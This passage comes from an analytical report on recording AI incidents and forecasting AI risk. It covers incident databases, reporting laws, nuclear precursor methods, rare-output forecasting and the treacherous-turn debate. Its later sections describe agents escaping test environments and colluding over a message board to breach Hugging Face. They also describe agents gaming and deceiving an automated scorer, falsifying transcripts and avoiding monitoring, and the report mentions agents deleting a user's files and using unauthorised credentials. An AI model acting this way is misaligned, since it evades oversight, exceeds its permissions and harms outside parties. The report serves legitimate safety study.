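The count of 844 includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so, whereas Stanford HAI counted only incidents. The monitor's hazard category is broad, and in November 2026 it included Norway's restrictions on new data centres and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. If January 2026 had the same mix, that month's 435 incidents would imply a combined total of about 690 incidents and hazards.

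The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, the month after Cebrian and colleagues' data end. Until then it had used traditional machine learning to identify incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model now discards events that seem irrelevant, a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards, and the models then check the individual articles. The OECD is relabelling its older records in the same way, so it is replacing the series that Cebrian and colleagues extrapolated. Nobody can therefore score their forecast by comparing it with new monthly figures.

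The monitor's totals allow a rough check. They rose from 14,530 incidents and hazards around the middle of 2026 to about 18,935 in November, an increase of about 4,400 in roughly half a year, or over 700 a month. Relabelled older events may account for part of the increase. This rate is consistent with the average case but does not rule out the other two.

The current method also distorts the counts. The monitor attaches articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate event, so a death that leads to a lawsuit months later can count twice.

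The scenarios would be hard to refute even with a stable series, because they range from a decline to a tripling of the peak and Cebrian and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Cebrian and colleagues wanted to show that reports may outgrow regulators' capacity to examine them, and a forecast of reports is the right kind for planning staff numbers. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous AI will be in 2030, because it combines press coverage, use and harm in a single number.

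### Why companies keep their incidents to themselves

The companies that run AI systems know the most about how those systems fail, but they contribute little to incident databases. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, acknowledges that the network of corporate and government databases he had hoped for has not materialised, and he blames liability. A plaintiff must show harm to win damages, and incident records describe harm. If a company writes a frank account of what went wrong and why, a court may order it to give that account to the people suing it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome.

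Many companies collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purpose without using the word "harm". McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make each company's products safer, but other companies would learn nothing from it. Aviation addressed a similar fear of punishment by protecting people who report incidents.

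McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, because they have long collected reports of software vulnerabilities and companies object less. H.R. 9333, a bill before the US Congress since June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

Two existing laws make some reports compulsory. Sidhu and colleagues set out their thresholds:

| | California's SB 53 | Article 73 of the EU AI Act |
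|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Developers of frontier models | High-risk AI systems |
| Reportable events | Tampering with or theft of model weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment |
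| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and a New York law that uses its definition takes effect in January 2027. Under the EU's original timetable, Article 73 would apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which Article 73 depends on. Article 55 separately covers the most capable general-purpose models.

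These laws will add little to the public record. Neither requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, the kind of case behind several recent lawsuits, would not normally meet any of SB 53's criteria. The laws also leave out almost all near misses. Only California's clause on deception covers events in which nobody was harmed, and it excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit.

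### Recording causes

News reports seldom explain why a system failed. For example, in November 2026 the OECD monitor recorded that Anthropic's Claude had deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a routine editing task. The professor later recovered the files. The entry identifies the system and the damage, but it doesn't include enough detail for an engineer to prevent a repeat.

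*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, proposes what information to collect about incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as editing files, instead of only answering questions. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, the framework divides causes into three groups: system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as the tools an agent can use or malicious instructions hidden in what it reads; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. It also specifies the activity logs and system information that an investigator needs to tell which of these causes applied.

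In the professor's case, a label such as "lack of robustness" would fit three possible causes with different remedies. Training might have rewarded the model for finishing tasks without checking them, which would call for new training. The software might have allowed deletion without confirmation, which would call for tighter permissions. Or the model might have misread the request, which would call for a clarifying question.

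Logs can contain private conversations, and the memory systems of some agents may not keep enough for anyone to reconstruct what happened. Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38% of the incidents. Logs of failures also leave out the runs in which the agent edited files without deleting any. Developers and their business customers hold most of this information, and the liability that keeps them from sharing incidents is greater for a detailed account of the cause.

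## Whether recorded failures can predict those of more advanced AI

If a developer had complete logs of every run of its model, and they contained no catastrophe, it could still conclude rather little about the risk of one. Suppose each run independently has the same chance *p* of catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

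After a million runs without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is three per million runs. If people then used the model a billion times a year, a rate at that bound would mean 3,000 catastrophes a year. Lowering the bound to one catastrophe a year would take three billion clean runs. The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero, but we can't establish that from the clean record alone. Copies of one model also share weaknesses, so a million runs may contain much less information than a million independent trials.

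### Adding up precursors at nuclear plants

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence occurred at Three Mile Island with the reactor at nearly full power, and about half the core melted.

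The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor program estimates how likely events like the one at Davis-Besse were to lead to core damage. Its analysts use a model of each plant that gives the chance that each pump, valve or operator action fails when needed. They mark as failed whatever failed in the real event, then calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too, which is the event's conditional probability of core damage. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives an estimated accident rate.

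For example, suppose three precursors in 500 reactor-years had conditional probabilities of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0005. The probabilities add up to 0.0125, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 2.5 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. If the analysts knew only that 500 reactor-years had passed without core damage, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 600 per 100,000.

The extra precision comes from the model of the accident's remaining steps. If the first event's true conditional probability was 0.1 instead of 0.01, the estimated rate is about eight times too low. Engineers can defend these probabilities for a reactor because they know how a stuck valve leads to a molten core and can test the parts separately. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. When an agent breaks out of a test environment, the chance that this ends in catastrophe depends on what the agent would do next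 and who would notice, and no one can yet credibly estimate the probabilities for either.

### Forecasting rare outputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get a similar warning from answers that look safe. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query once but answer it on the thousandth attempt. The researchers estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to it shows the bad behaviour. A query that produces the behaviour once in a thousand attempts is a near miss that a single attempt would almost certainly not reveal.

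They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. For the highest scores, statistical theory suggests a straight-line relationship: if *S* is the share of queries that score above *Q*, then log *S* = *aQ* + *b*, where *a* is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in their test set. In a deployment of *n* queries, the worst one should score about as high as the top 1/*n* of all queries, so they set *S* = 1/*n*:

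log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*, and therefore *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The paper prints the second formula with the sign of *b* reversed.) Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

In practice, −log *p* for the worst query, where *p* is its probability of success, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 8 for 100 queries and 4 for 1,000. The worst of 100 queries then succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 about once in 55. If the pattern continues, the value will be 2 for 10,000 queries and 1 for 100,000, so the worst query in the largest group should succeed more than a third of the time.

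Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The forecast's average error was still about 50-fold, so some misses must have been very large, though mostly where the probabilities were tiny.

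The method assumes that the model stays the same and that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for models. The method also can't forecast a bad behaviour unless someone has specified it in advance.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations with an older model to predict how a new one will behave. The researchers have the new model write the last reply in each conversation and count how often it misbehaves. In a study of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they looked at the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. But the conversations come from people using the older model, and people may give a more capable one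 different work.

### The treacherous turn and the first critical try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a future in which people draw the wrong conclusion from a good accident record. Early AI systems cause accidents with vehicles and drones. Better systems cause fewer, and after years of such data the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Then a system becomes too powerful for anyone to stop and turns on its makers, which Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*. An AI with harmful goals has a reason to behave well while people can still shut it down, and that reason disappears once they can't.

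If a trustworthy system and a treacherous one would both behave perfectly during testing, perfect behaviour is no evidence for either, however long it lasts. The 3/*n* bound fails too, because it assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same in every run, when in fact it stays near zero until the system is powerful enough and then jumps. Bostrom adds that a treacherous turn doesn't require deception. A system built to please its sponsor might do so through useful work until it can manipulate the sponsor's brain directly.

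Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He also expects methods that work on weak systems to fail on dangerous ones. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

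Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that the first critical try must succeed but argued that researchers can learn useful things before it. For instance, they can provoke deception in weaker systems and find out which remedies work. He also conceded that there may be no clear alarm, and that experts may not agree on the danger until it is serious.

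The two sides disagree mainly about whether recorded failures and those of more advanced AI share causes. Small accidents at the Texas City refinery were informative when they shared causes with the explosion, and the same condition applies to AI. If a weak model cheats on tests because training rewarded high scores however it got them, and a stronger model would seize resources for the same reason, the cheating is a precursor. If the stronger model's danger comes from a new ability to hide its goals, fixing the cheating may do little about it. The size of the step between models also matters, because with small steps each model would be a reasonable guide to the next. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that their argument depends on a sudden jump in capability.

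When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches open misbehaviour would probably catch worse tendencies too. It added that much less misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that without deep access to a company's internal systems, outsiders can't tell whether a drop in detected misbehaviour means that models have improved or that they have become better at hiding it.

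### The Hugging Face breach

Two weeks after METR published that evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to do better on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own side until July 19, six days after the main attack ended.

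*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

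These agents' actions were far from independent. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the main attack took part in it. A safety record compiled from agents working alone could not have been used to estimate the chance of so many joining in.

### What the earlier records contained

OpenAI had recorded a small version of this behaviour almost two years before. In a cybersecurity test, its o1 model was given a broken task and got the answer by using access it wasn't meant to have. OpenAI (2024) called the behaviour benign but said it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same means, such as gaining access to more resources, to be useful for very different goals.

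By 2026, cases of AI agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions were common. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents routinely overreaching or deceiving when they faced hard tasks. It also notes that, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

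The reports on GPT-5.6 came closest to a forecast. OpenAI used the replay method on its own staff's coding work to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take seriously objectionable actions, such as disabling monitoring or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size, so the forecast was right for the conditions it covered. OpenAI also described a case in which the model used credentials its user hadn't authorised, but stressed that the absolute rates were low.

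Those rates came from ordinary coding, whereas the breach happened in a test with many impossible tasks, very long working times and reduced safeguards. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Applying a rate from normal use to the July test could therefore have given an estimate that was too low by a similar factor.

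The reports were a poorer guide to what the agents could accomplish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 26, 2026) reported that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. That may have been accurate for Sol working alone, but the research model drove most of the attack, and hundreds of its copies shared discoveries.

In May, METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It expected that within months such deployments would become substantially harder to stop. The coordination in July fits this forecast fairly well, although OpenAI had started the agents itself and they were trying to pass a test. METR gave no probability and named neither a target nor a type of test,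 so its forecast was a reason to tighten security generally. After the breach, the press reported that people had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to such incidents.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's logs were far more specific than anything it had published. According to the company's technical report, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May, and by May 26 some had reached the internet from an environment meant to block access. An internal team noticed both around that time. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in the same cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

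A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. The next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) brought the earlier breach of the internal service to wider attention in August.

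These events were precursors in the strict sense, since they involved the same test, the same kind of shortcut and some of the same infrastructure. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. An analyst using the nuclear method would have had to estimate in June how likely agents with this much access were to attack an outside company. Even a rough estimate of 5% would have been a strong reason to stop the run.

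### Tens of thousands of smaller episodes

The breach prompted wider searches of the companies' records. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article published on September 26, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken problematic steps, including escaping test environments and trying to avoid monitoring. Some attempts failed, some took place in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

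Calculating a rate from the total requires the number of runs, which Mills's sources give only as hundreds of thousands or more. Thirty thousand episodes would be 10% of 300,000 runs but 0.1% of 30 million. A rate from one test doesn't show the overall rate either. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one test, but that test's tasks were impossible to complete without escaping.

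Reviewers have to decide which episodes matter. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large volumes of automated alerts already burden the people who must check them. A useful ranking would put an unauthorised message between agents above a false claim to have finished a task if the message completes more of the steps toward a serious attack. Ranking episodes this way requires a model of the steps that remain before such an attack.

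Other attacks with the same cause as the Hugging Face breach remain plausible, although a repeat of the same attack may be unlikely. The underlying behaviour had appeared in several models and at more than one company, and OpenAI found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. The breach did occur under an unusual combination of conditions, and Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off for that reason and because controls have improved since.

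So far, the events of 2026 fit Christiano's view better than Bostrom's scenario. The record was getting worse before the breach, and the agents often described their cheating openly in their written reasoning. Smaller failures revealed the kind of behaviour that led to the breach but not its scale, and OpenAI failed to act on the most informative of them in time. The breach did not test Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try, because Hugging Face could contain the attack and OpenAI could shut the agents down.

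Such records may also become less reliable. Models that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, which makes test records less representative of ordinary use. None of the agents in METR's catalogue had effectively erased evidence from their logs. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined from the July test, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use.
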